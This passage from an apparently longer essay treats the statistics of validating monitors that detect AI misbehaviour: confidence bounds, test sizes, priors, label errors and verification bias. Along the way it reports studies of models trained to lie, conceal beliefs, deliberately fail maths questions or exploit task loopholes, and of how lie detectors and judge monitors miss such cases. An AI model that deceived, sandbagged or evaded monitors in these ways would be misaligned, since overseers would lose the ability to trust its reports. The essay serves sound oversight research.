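Suppose a monitor makes a certain kind of error with probability *q* in each session, and the errors are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* sessions is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *q* grows. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *q*:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

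The approximation works because ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 100 clean sessions, the bound is 2.95% by the exact formula and 3% by the approximation. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations on a series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications.

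The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a result this good would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients given a new dye has had such a reaction. The upper bound on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Even if the two dyes were equally risky, there would be about a 78% chance that none of 167 patients reacted, so the result is almost no evidence of which is safer.

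Published intervals are directly comparable only if they use the same convention. A two-sided 95% interval normally leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, no error is possible at the lower end, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. That limit is about 3.7/*n*, compared with 3/*n* for a one-sided 95% bound. For no errors in 50 sessions, the limits are 7.1% and 5.8% respectively. The bounds below are one-sided at 95% unless marked otherwise.

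### When a few errors occur

If the test produces *k* errors, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing *k* or fewer. The upper bound is the value of *q* that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}q^i(1-q)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

This is the exact binomial bound, which most statistical software computes. When *q* is small, it is about 4.7/*n* for one error, 6.3/*n* for two and 7.8/*n* for three. A lower bound comes from the chance of seeing *k* or more errors.

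Most introductory textbooks give a different formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the count follows a bell curve. When a test finds no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if it were certain that errors never happen. The formula also does badly with small counts. For one false alarm in 1,000 benign sessions, it gives a 95% interval from −0.10% to 0.30%, while the exact interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. It has the same problem with sensitivities near 100%. In the office tasks described earlier, Qwen 3.8 27B disclosed 9 of 10 violations, and the textbook formula puts its disclosure rate between 71% and 109%. The exact interval, 56% to 99.7%, is so wide that the result hardly distinguishes a reliable reporter from a mediocre one.

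### The number of sessions needed

Solving the bounds for the number of sessions gives the required test size. The sensitivity rows show the numbers of misbehaving sessions and misses, and the false-alarm rows show the numbers of benign sessions and false alarms. Larger numbers are rounded.

| To show at 95% confidence | Sessions if no errors occur | If one occurs | If two occur |
|---|---|---|---|
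| Sensitivity above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Sensitivity above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Sensitivity above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| False-alarm rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| False-alarm rate below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| False-alarm rate below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

For half the alarms to be true at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than the 0.009% given earlier. Showing this takes about 33,000 benign sessions with no false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 330,000. A single false alarm raises the number of sessions needed by almost 60%.

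These are the smallest tests that could succeed, and a good monitor may still fail them. A monitor whose false-alarm rate is half the limit passes the no-error test only 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit passes only 74% of the time. A developer who believes the true rate is about 0.01% and wants to show that it is below 0.1% would do better to plan for 4,740 benign sessions and allow one false alarm, which raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92%. Similarly, a monitor that catches 98% of misbehaviour has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 cases in a test meant to show a sensitivity of 95%.

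### What the two results guarantee together

Precision depends on both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, so a study needs sessions with misbehaviour and sessions without it. The next table shows the precision calculated from the lowest sensitivity and the highest false-alarm rate consistent with a perfect result.

| Bad sessions, all caught | Benign sessions, no false alarm | Guaranteed precision at 1 in 1,000 | Guaranteed precision at 1 in 10,000 |
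|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 300 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 59 | 3,000 | 49% | 9% |
| 299 | 3,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 59 | 30,000 | 90% | 49% |
| 59 | 300,000 | 99% | 90% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a perfect score on more than 3,000 sessions guarantees only that about one alarm in eleven is true. Adding 240 more misbehaving sessions hardly changes that. Extra misbehaving sessions mainly help with judging whether clean reports can be trusted.

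A perfect result on the 59 bad and 3,000 benign sessions supports a claim of 9% precision at 95% confidence, because any pair of rates that gives a precision below 9.1% would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Combining separate bounds on the two rates gives a weaker guarantee. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Computing each bound at 97.5% instead gives 95% confidence overall, but the guaranteed precision is then only about 7%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. The effect is large here, since a perfect result on both parts of the test would occur only 0.25% of the time if both rates were exactly at their 95% limits.

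These calculations assume the base rate is known. If misbehaviour actually occurs in 1 session in 50,000, the same perfect result guarantees a precision of only about 2%.

### How much published designs can show

In the injected-concept experiments, Lindsey's 100 clean control trials are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%. The replication in Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) had 30 clean controls with Qwen3-235B and 50 with Llama 3.1 405B, which are consistent with rates of up to 9.5% and 5.8%. At its best layer, the Qwen model claimed to detect 54% of injections, counting only coherent answers. If its false-alarm rate were 9.5% and a state occurred in 1 session in 1,000, about 0.6% of its positive reports of that state would be true.

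Even these bounds assume that each control is a separate case. Nothing was injected in Lederman and Mahowald's controls, so they may have differed only in the random seed. If so, the test shows how consistently each model answers one prompt, and 3,000 more runs would not show how it answers a different one. Some of their other controls suggest that this matters. Qwen had a perfect record on undisturbed prompts, but with a concept injected at one particular layer and strength, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and answered yes to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time.

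In *Spilling the Beans*, the 80 control transcripts, each questioned ten times, gave 800 answers. A few of these may have been false admissions, but if none were and the answers were independent, the upper bound on the false-admission rate would be 0.4%. If the model would always answer the same way about a given transcript, the study has only 80 cases and the bound is 3.7%. It would rise to about 5.8% if one transcript had a false admission, and to 7.7% if two did. For misbehaviour in 1 session in 10,000, with a sensitivity of 97%, a bound of 0.4% guarantees a precision of about 2.5%, and a bound of 3.7% guarantees about 0.3%.

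Survey statisticians handle this kind of repetition with the design effect. If each session contributes *m* answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same session, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective sample size} = \frac{\text{number of answers}}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound if no false alarms |
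|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 800 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 421 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 145 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 80 | 3.7% |

Even a modest correlation ρ between cases in the same session can halve the effective sample size. The formula that adjusts for this is least useful when a test produces no false alarms, which is when a developer most wants it. Estimating ρ requires comparing how much false alarms vary between sessions and within them, and such a test has no variation to compare. The formula also corrects the spread of an average, while the zero-error bound depends on the probability of seeing no errors, which can differ between two monitors with the same average rate and the same ρ. A developer could borrow ρ from another test, but would have little reason to expect the same value with a different prompt or model.

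The safe choice is to count each session once and call it a false alarm if any of the ten answers is a false admission. If the sessions are independent, the resulting bound of 3.7% on the false-alarm rate for a single question holds for any ρ, because a false admission is at least as likely somewhere in ten answers as in any one of them. This method discards any extra information from the repeated questions.

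The sessions may not be independent either, because the 80 control transcripts come from only four tasks. If some tasks regularly provoke false admissions and others never do, the ones that do could make up as much as 53% of all tasks even if none of these four produced any. This extreme case is unlikely, but it shows why 20 new tasks with one transcript each would be more informative than 20 more transcripts of an existing task.

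Some states, such as a hidden aim that came from training, persist across a model's conversations, so each model counts as only one test case. A developer would need 29 separately trained models with known aims to show a sensitivity above 90%, and every model's self-report would have to reveal its aim.

### Why real misbehaviour cannot fill the study

The most convincing test would use misbehaviour that occurred in real work. Thirty such cases would be just enough to show a sensitivity above 90%, if the monitor caught them all. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, 3 million sessions would contain thirty cases on average, but a developer would need about 4 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least thirty.

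Reviewers would also have to check every session fully, including those in which nothing looked wrong. If they read only the sessions that the self-report monitor flagged, they would never find the misbehaviour it missed. If they used another monitor to pick out suspicious sessions, they would find only the kinds of misbehaviour that monitor can detect. At ten minutes per session, checking 3 million sessions would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 years of full-time work for one person.

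Benign sessions are far easier to get than sessions containing misbehaviour. A developer can run the monitor on 30,000 ordinary sessions and investigate only the alarms, because a session that raised no alarm cannot be a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about three sessions would contain misbehaviour, too few to affect the calculation. This mostly takes computing time. So a study will usually combine a large sample of real benign sessions with a few dozen or a few hundred constructed test cases, and it will have stronger evidence for the false-alarm rate than for the sensitivity.

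### Using prior knowledge

The zero-error bound ignores everything known before the test. A Bayesian analysis begins with a probability distribution over the false-alarm rate, the prior, and updates it with the results. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which acts as if one had already seen *a* false alarms in *a* + *b* benign sessions. After *k* false alarms in *n* new sessions, the expected rate is

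$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a case with much the same arithmetic as a self-report monitor. An experimental programme had tested 13,000 newborns for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000, with no positive results. Then Casey, Smith's newborn daughter, tested positive. The probability that she had the disorder would be 100% using the observed false-alarm rate of zero but 1.7% using the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, a range too wide to guide advice to a family.

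After talking to the test's developers, Smith and colleagues chose a prior with an average of 1 false alarm in 1,000 (*a* = 1, *b* = 999). The 13,000 clean results lowered the expected false-alarm rate to 1 in 14,000. At that rate, the probability that Casey had the disorder was 5.3%, and follow-up tests showed that she didn't have it.

The answer still depended on the prior. Smith and colleagues also tried a prior with the same average but more confidence in it, which gave an expected rate of 1 in 2,300 after the data. Another prior began at 1 in 4,000 with more uncertainty and ended at 1 in 30,000. By the precision formula, those rates would put the probability of the disorder at about 0.9% and 11%. So 13,000 tests were not enough to bring estimates from reasonable priors within a factor of ten of each other.

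According to Winkler and colleagues, using a "noninformative" prior, meant to express ignorance, does not remove the need to choose a prior when the count is zero, because the usual candidates give different results. Two of the most common set *a* and *b* both to 1 or both to 0.5. After 3,000 benign sessions with no false alarms, the expected false-alarm rate is 0.033% with the first and 0.017% with the second. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 95%, those rates give precisions of 22% and 36% respectively. Before any data, both priors also assign a 50% probability to false-alarm rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a monitor worth testing.

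Winkler and colleagues make another point that applies to alarms. Using the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is cautious when deciding whether to accept a monitor, but using it after an alarm has gone off makes the alarm look less credible. In Casey's case, it cut the probability of a serious disorder to about a third of the best estimate. A reviewer who does the same with a model's admission of sabotage may dismiss it too easily, so the expected rate is better for judging an individual alarm.

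Software engineers have argued for decades over how much prior knowledge can contribute. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They showed that if someone with no useful prior belief watches a program run without failure for any length of time, they should expect only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. Supporting a median of a billion hours before the next failure would therefore require watching the program for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

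A strong prior can shorten the test only by assuming what the test was meant to show. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand. The claim follows only if the engineer believed before testing that the program had a nearly even chance (46%) of running a million hours without failure. For a monitor, the equivalent would be testing 30 benign sessions and claiming to expect no false alarm in the next 30,000.

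A developer might base a belief that strong on earlier monitors built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini treat such a track record as a run of successes too. If all *n* earlier products met their requirement, and one began with no opinion, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good monitors, the probability for the sixth is therefore about 86%, provided that it resembles the others, which a new model may not. Combining a track record with a clean test supports a stronger claim than either alone, but the improvement was modest in their analysis.

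Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that the lowest failure rate that can be validated depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They deny having set a general limit of about 1 in 10,000, as some readers of their earlier work had concluded. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether the procedure that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted. Self-report monitors seem to be in a similar position. Testing 30,000 benign sessions is feasible, and most monitors don't need to meet a flight-control target of one in a billion. But there may be no real cases of deliberate sabotage with which to measure a monitor's sensitivity.

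### Extrapolating from graded scores

If the report gives a graded score, a developer might avoid testing 30,000 benign sessions by fitting a normal curve to the scores from a smaller sample, such as 500 sessions. The developer can then calculate the threshold that 0.01% of benign scores would exceed under that curve, which is 3.72 standard deviations above the mean.

This works only if the curve is accurate where there are no data. Suppose the scores follow a logistic distribution, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails, with the same mean and standard deviation. At the threshold that the normal curve predicts 1% of benign scores will exceed, the true share is 1.45%. In a sample of 500, that means about seven scores instead of five, a difference too small to notice. At the threshold meant to give 0.01%, the true share is 0.12%, twelve times what was intended. At a base rate of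 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 80%, precision would be 6% instead of the expected 44%.

Statisticians usually reduce this problem by fitting a curve only to the highest scores, say the top 1%, because the middle of the distribution is a poor guide to the tail. This avoids assuming that the whole distribution is normal, but it still assumes that the tail keeps the same form beyond the highest observed score. It also leaves little data to fit, since the top 1% of 3,000 benign sessions is only 30 scores.

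Neither method can anticipate false alarms that have a separate cause. For example, 1 benign session in 1,000 might contain a broken test that leads the model to apologise as if it had cheated. A sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including no such session, and researchers then couldn't tell from the scores that these sessions exist. If the apologies all score above the threshold, the false-alarm rate is at least 0.1%, whatever the fitted curve predicts. When many benign sessions tie at the highest score, or the report is only a yes or no, there is no tail to extrapolate. Extrapolation is useful for choosing a threshold to test, but it is hard to accept as evidence that the threshold works.

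### Stopping the test early

In a sequential test, the developer checks the results as they come in and stops when they are clear enough. Suppose the developer would accept a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and reject one with a rate of 0.1%, and allows about a 5% chance of a wrong decision in each case. After each benign session, the developer divides the probability of the results so far at the lower rate by their probability at the higher rate. The monitor passes if this ratio reaches 19 and fails if it falls to 1/19.

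Each clean session raises the ratio slightly, and each false alarm divides it by ten. A monitor with no false alarms passes after about 3,270 sessions, and each false alarm adds about 2,560 to that number. The monitor fails if it raises two false alarms in the first 1,840 or so sessions. On average, the test takes roughly 4,000 sessions if the true false-alarm rate is 0.01% and 2,500 if it is 0.1%. A test of fixed size with similar error rates needs 6,290 sessions.

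The saving is worthwhile, mostly because bad monitors fail quickly. But a monitor needs at least 3,270 clean sessions to pass, slightly more than the 3,000 the rule of three requires. The method also assumes that sessions are independent and that the error rate stays constant during the test, so the developer should draw sessions in random order instead of finishing one kind of task before starting the next.

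Developers have to fix the stopping rule before testing begins. A developer might plan for 3,000 sessions, get one false alarm, and then run another 1,740 to try to meet the standard for one false alarm. A developer who always did this would pass a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Continuing after every disappointing result would raise that chance further.

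Developers are more likely to respond to a false alarm by rewording the question or adjusting the threshold. This changes the monitor, so the earlier clean sessions are weaker evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with software repairs. A repair may introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't requires running the program for a long time without a failure. Later repairs also improve reliability less, because the faults that show up often are fixed first. In one command and control system, raising the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units, less than fourfold, took almost twelve times as much testing. A developer who removes the causes of false alarms one at a time should expect a similar pattern, and would need another 3,000 clean sessions after the last change to show a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

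## Whether the test cases and labels represent real misbehaviour

A larger test reduces only chance error. If a model admits 95% of its misbehaviour in a test but would admit only 40% in real work, running 30,000 test cases instead of 30 narrows the confidence interval around 95%. Researchers can't detect the gap from the test results alone. It may come from how they produced the misbehaviour, the mix of cases, the labels, or the choice of which sessions to check.

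### Misbehaviour produced on purpose

Serious misbehaviour is too rare to supply enough test cases, so researchers usually prompt or train a model to misbehave. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the two methods. It evaluates lie detectors rather than plain self-reports, but two of its four detectors ask the model questions and examine how it answers.

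The prompted lies came from 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, answering trivia questions. Each model answered each question once under a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once under one that encouraged lying. The results include only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer was probably not due to ignorance. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

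The trained lies come from 13 models, each made by training one of seven hidden behaviours into one of two Qwen models. One of these models treats every user as female. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses feminine verb forms. When asked whether the user is male or female, it says that it has no information, although it writes in its reasoning that it knows. Another model deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English.

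| Detector | What it examines | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | activations while the model writes its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | activations as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87, 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93, 0.62 |

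The figures are medians, and 0.5 is chance. All the detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, so a developer who tested only prompted lies might have expected lie detection to keep improving. Two of the three detectors in the table did little better than chance on the trained lies.

The Apollo probe's scores still carried some information about the trained lies, since their AUC was 0.75. But its threshold was set to flag only 1% of ordinary replies. Under the equal-spread model, a detector with that AUC and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches only about 8% of lies, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

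An earlier result for the same probe, a sensitivity of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate, depended on how the released code set the threshold. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of scoring each reply as a whole. Sensitivity fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected this mistake, which a bigger sample would not have revealed.

Some of the drop on trained lies came from the kind of lie rather than from the training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already close to chance when a Qwen model was only prompted to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted behaviour, so training seems to have caused its drop. That probe is the closest of the four to a self-report monitor, because it reads the model's state while the model answers a question about its own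 honesty. Its drop is a reason to doubt that the 97% sensitivity in *Spilling the Beans*, where the hidden objectives were in the prompt, would hold for objectives learned in training.

The fourth detector was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test design inflates this score. The researchers had trained the models on transcripts with open reasoning about the hidden behaviour, and they discarded any run whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The judge was therefore tested only on lies that were evident from the reasoning.

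### Proving that the model believes otherwise

The researchers discarded those runs because they define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Labelling a statement as a lie therefore requires evidence that the model believes otherwise, perhaps from its reasoning or from its behaviour in another context. Finding that evidence is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, and there is no obvious way to avoid it.

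Without this verification, the labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model, trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time on new questions.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe several ways in which an apparent lie may not be one. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be following a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, without intending to mislead her. A model may also be writing fiction. In one published test, the model is cast as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about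 its own posture and gaze. A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think Gemini believed a prompt that told it that it was Qwen, because it kept to this identity so firmly.

These problems could bias the results for self-reports in either direction. A model that treats the scenario as a game may readily admit misbehaviour because nothing is at stake, or it may stay in character and deny it. A model that believes its false statement will answer "no" when asked whether it lied, and the test will wrongly count that answer as a miss.

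Acts are easier to label than beliefs. A log records whether an agent edited a test file, so labelling the edit doesn't require knowing what the agent believed. But a correctly labelled case may still not represent real misbehaviour. If a user instructs an agent to edit the tests, the agent has little reason to hide it, so its admission is weak evidence of whether it would report cheating it had chosen to do itself.

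How certain we need to be about a model's beliefs depends on how we will use its reports. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" from a "strong hope" for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they can be one auditing tool among several. For that, a moderate signal is enough, even if the detector responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying specifically. A test need only show that the detector helps to catch bad behaviour. The weak hope also makes sense because a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and then even a perfectly honest report would not reveal the goal.

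The strong hope is to support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has this goal". Such claims would be very valuable because a model that carries out a sophisticated plan over many sessions without getting caught probably has to know its goal in many contexts. Evidence of the goal would also be a better guide to future harm than a single bad act, which might be a mistake. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from supporting the strong hope, while the weak hope remains plausible. That seems right for self-reports too. A model's denial is poor evidence that it has no hidden aim, though an admission can be a good reason to investigate.

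Real concealment may be harder to detect than their tests suggest, because they did not train any model to evade the detectors. A capable model might also recognise a test and tell lies that are easier to detect than those it would tell in real use. They know of no study of this possibility for lie detection.

### False confessions

A constructed test also needs models that lack the behaviour, because some models confess to behaviour they don't have. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, with 40 questions on each. It falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model trained to have the behaviour confessed 90% of the time, a confession would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 at a false-confession rate of 20%, and 36 at a rate of 2.5%.

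These are percentages of questions put to one model, so they don't estimate how often models in general confess falsely. But many of the models trained for auditing research are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and an admission from one of them means little until someone has asked the original the same question. The original Llama and a version trained to have a hidden objective both said yes when asked whether they had a "hidden objective", and both said no when asked about a "secret objective". Someone who tested only the trained version would count the yes as a success, although the question did not distinguish the two models. The trained version also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world.

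The researchers who built the Did-You-Lie probe discarded cases in which the model had answered honestly and then falsely confessed to lying. That may be sensible for training a detector, but removing such cases from a test set would hide false alarms that should be counted.

### An average over different kinds of misbehaviour

Suppose that 95% of the misbehaviour in a test consists of honest mistakes, which the model reports 95% of the time, and the other 5% consists of acts it conceals and never reports. The overall sensitivity in the test is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If concealed acts make up half of the misbehaviour in real use, sensitivity there is 47.5%, and if the developer cares only about concealed acts, the relevant sensitivity is zero.

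The test would probably not reveal this, because only about three of the 59 misbehaving sessions would involve concealment, and three extra misses could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

An external monitor can be much better at detecting one kind of misbehaviour than another. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, trained a small Qwen model to recognise code that violated safety rules. Its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to 0%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of the code that exploited a loophole in the task. Its overall sensitivity would therefore be 91% on a test with nine unsafe programs for every loophole exploit, 57% on an even mix, and 23% with one unsafe program for every nine loophole exploits. Even when trained on every kind of misbehaviour together, the monitor missed 70% of loophole cases that differed from its training examples,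 up from 49% before any training.

The false-alarm rate also varies by kind of misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors. The models were best at catching safety and permission violations, but asking them to quote evidence of such violations made them flag many more harmless responses. They often missed answers that a misleading cue had swayed, but raised few false alarms on these tasks.

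Tests tend to include too many clear cases because researchers can verify those. For the loophole cases, Yang and colleagues kept a response only if two experts agreed that it exploited the task, and only if they could pair it with a clearly benign response to the same request. This filter makes the labels trustworthy, but it leaves out the ambiguous sessions that are common in real work and probably hardest for any monitor to judge.

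### How wrong labels distort the result

When the developer cannot tell from how a test case was built whether it contains misbehaviour, a person or a judge model has to label it. If misbehaviour is rare, even a good judge can make a good monitor look useless. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are bad. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% labels 95 of the bad sessions as bad, along with about 5,000 benign ones. A perfect monitor flags exactly the 100 bad sessions. Scored against the judge's labels, it catches only 95 of about 5,095 sessions labelled bad, so its sensitivity appears to be about 2%.

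The distortion depends heavily on the base rate.

| True base rate | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

A judge that works well on a balanced test set may therefore be unusable for measuring sensitivity on real traffic, where misbehaviour is rare. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds the same problem in medicine, where an imperfect reference test distorts measured sensitivity more as the disease becomes rarer. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity can get a Matthews correlation coefficient (a measure of agreement between verdicts and labels) close to zero when the labels are imperfect and one class is very rare.

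These calculations assume that the monitor and the judge make unrelated mistakes. Shared mistakes instead make the monitor look more accurate than it is. For example, a monitor might raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, and the judge might read the model's confession before deciding whether each alarm is true. If the confession persuades the judge in all the true cases and half of the false ones, the monitor's precision appears to be about 50% instead of 0.9%.

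Errors in published labels can be large. One public test set pressures models to give wrong answers to questions that could help someone build a weapon, and labels some of those answers as lies. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct for Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checker can also be wrong, but their spot checks suggested that about a third of the questions in the underlying set had faulty answers.

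Smith and colleagues point out that when labels are taken from a model's reasoning, any deception the model doesn't put into words is labelled benign. If a self-report monitor caught such a case, the test would count it as a false alarm.

### Correcting a measured rate

If one knows how often the judge errs, one can correct the rate of misbehaviour that it reports. Let *a* be the judge's sensitivity and *b* its false-alarm rate. The share of sessions it flags is

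$$m = pa + (1-p)b$$

and solving for the true base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

$$p = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

In the public coding sessions described earlier, a judge model flagged 1.9% for severe monitor evasion. If the judge had a hypothetical sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate would be (0.019 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.0%, and just over half of the flagged sessions would be false alarms. This estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. At 0.5%, the corrected rate is about 1.6%. At 2%, it is slightly below zero, so false alarms alone could account for every session the judge flagged.

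Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to judge models. They show that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The made-up judge here switches from overstating to understating at a true rate of about 9%. Serious misbehaviour is nearly always rarer than that, so the judge's raw figures would overstate it.

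They also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which are estimated from human-labelled cases. Suppose the judge flagged 95 of 5,000 sessions and had correctly judged 90 of 100 labelled bad cases and 990 of 1,000 labelled benign ones. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%. With ten times as many labelled benign cases and the same error rates, it narrows to between 0.6% and 1.5%. When misbehaviour is rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into benign cases.

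The correction can't recover information the judge never had. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored customer transactions handled by AI agents and caught only about a fifth of the defects. On one set of conversations that contained defects, the judge flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct. If such a judge flagged one case in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates.

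A developer can also try to correct the estimate of a monitor's sensitivity by applying the formula separately to sessions with and without an alarm. For the perfect monitor in the example, this gives the correct answer of 100% if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly. But if the judge wrongly flags 0.51% of the sessions without an alarm and the developer believes the figure is 0.50%, the formula adds about 106 missed cases that do not exist, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 49%. Hardly anyone will know a judge's false-positive rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so this method is of little use when the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

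A judge's error rates may also depend on which model it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models decide whether answers to exam questions were correct, and measured each judge's quality as its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler corrected the results for both models using error rates measured on only one, a comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

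### Checking only the flagged sessions

Reviewers who check only the flagged sessions find none of the monitor's misses, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Checking a few of the sessions without an alarm reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are bad, and a monitor catches 50 of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reviewers check every alarm and a random tenth of the other sessions, where they find about 5 of the 50 misses. The monitor caught 50 of the 55 bad sessions they found, so its sensitivity appears to be 91% when it is 50%. Its false-alarm rate appears to be about 9%, because the checked sessions include all the false alarms but only a tenth of the good sessions that raised no alarm. Of the three measures, only the precision, 0.5%, is right, because reviewers checked every alarm.

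Medical researchers call this verification bias. For example, doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test result is above a certain level, so they know little about the cancers that the blood test misses. Police research has the same problem. According to *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, two of the three studies ran laboratory tests only on people officers had already judged to be under the influence of drugs. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

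The usual remedy, due to Begg and Greenes, is to weight each checked session by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If reviewers read a random tenth of the silent sessions, each miss they find counts as ten, and the estimate in the example returns to 50%. But the correction is unreliable when there are few misses to find, according to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. If reviewers read only 1% of the silent sessions, or about 9,900 transcripts, they have a 61% chance of finding none of the 50 misses and estimating the sensitivity at 100%. If they find one, it counts as 100 misses, and the estimate is 33%.

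A less obvious bias arises when unflagged sessions get a weaker check than flagged ones, such as a judge model's quick verdict instead of a person's careful reading. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that using the better reference test only for positive results makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

### A protocol for the validation study

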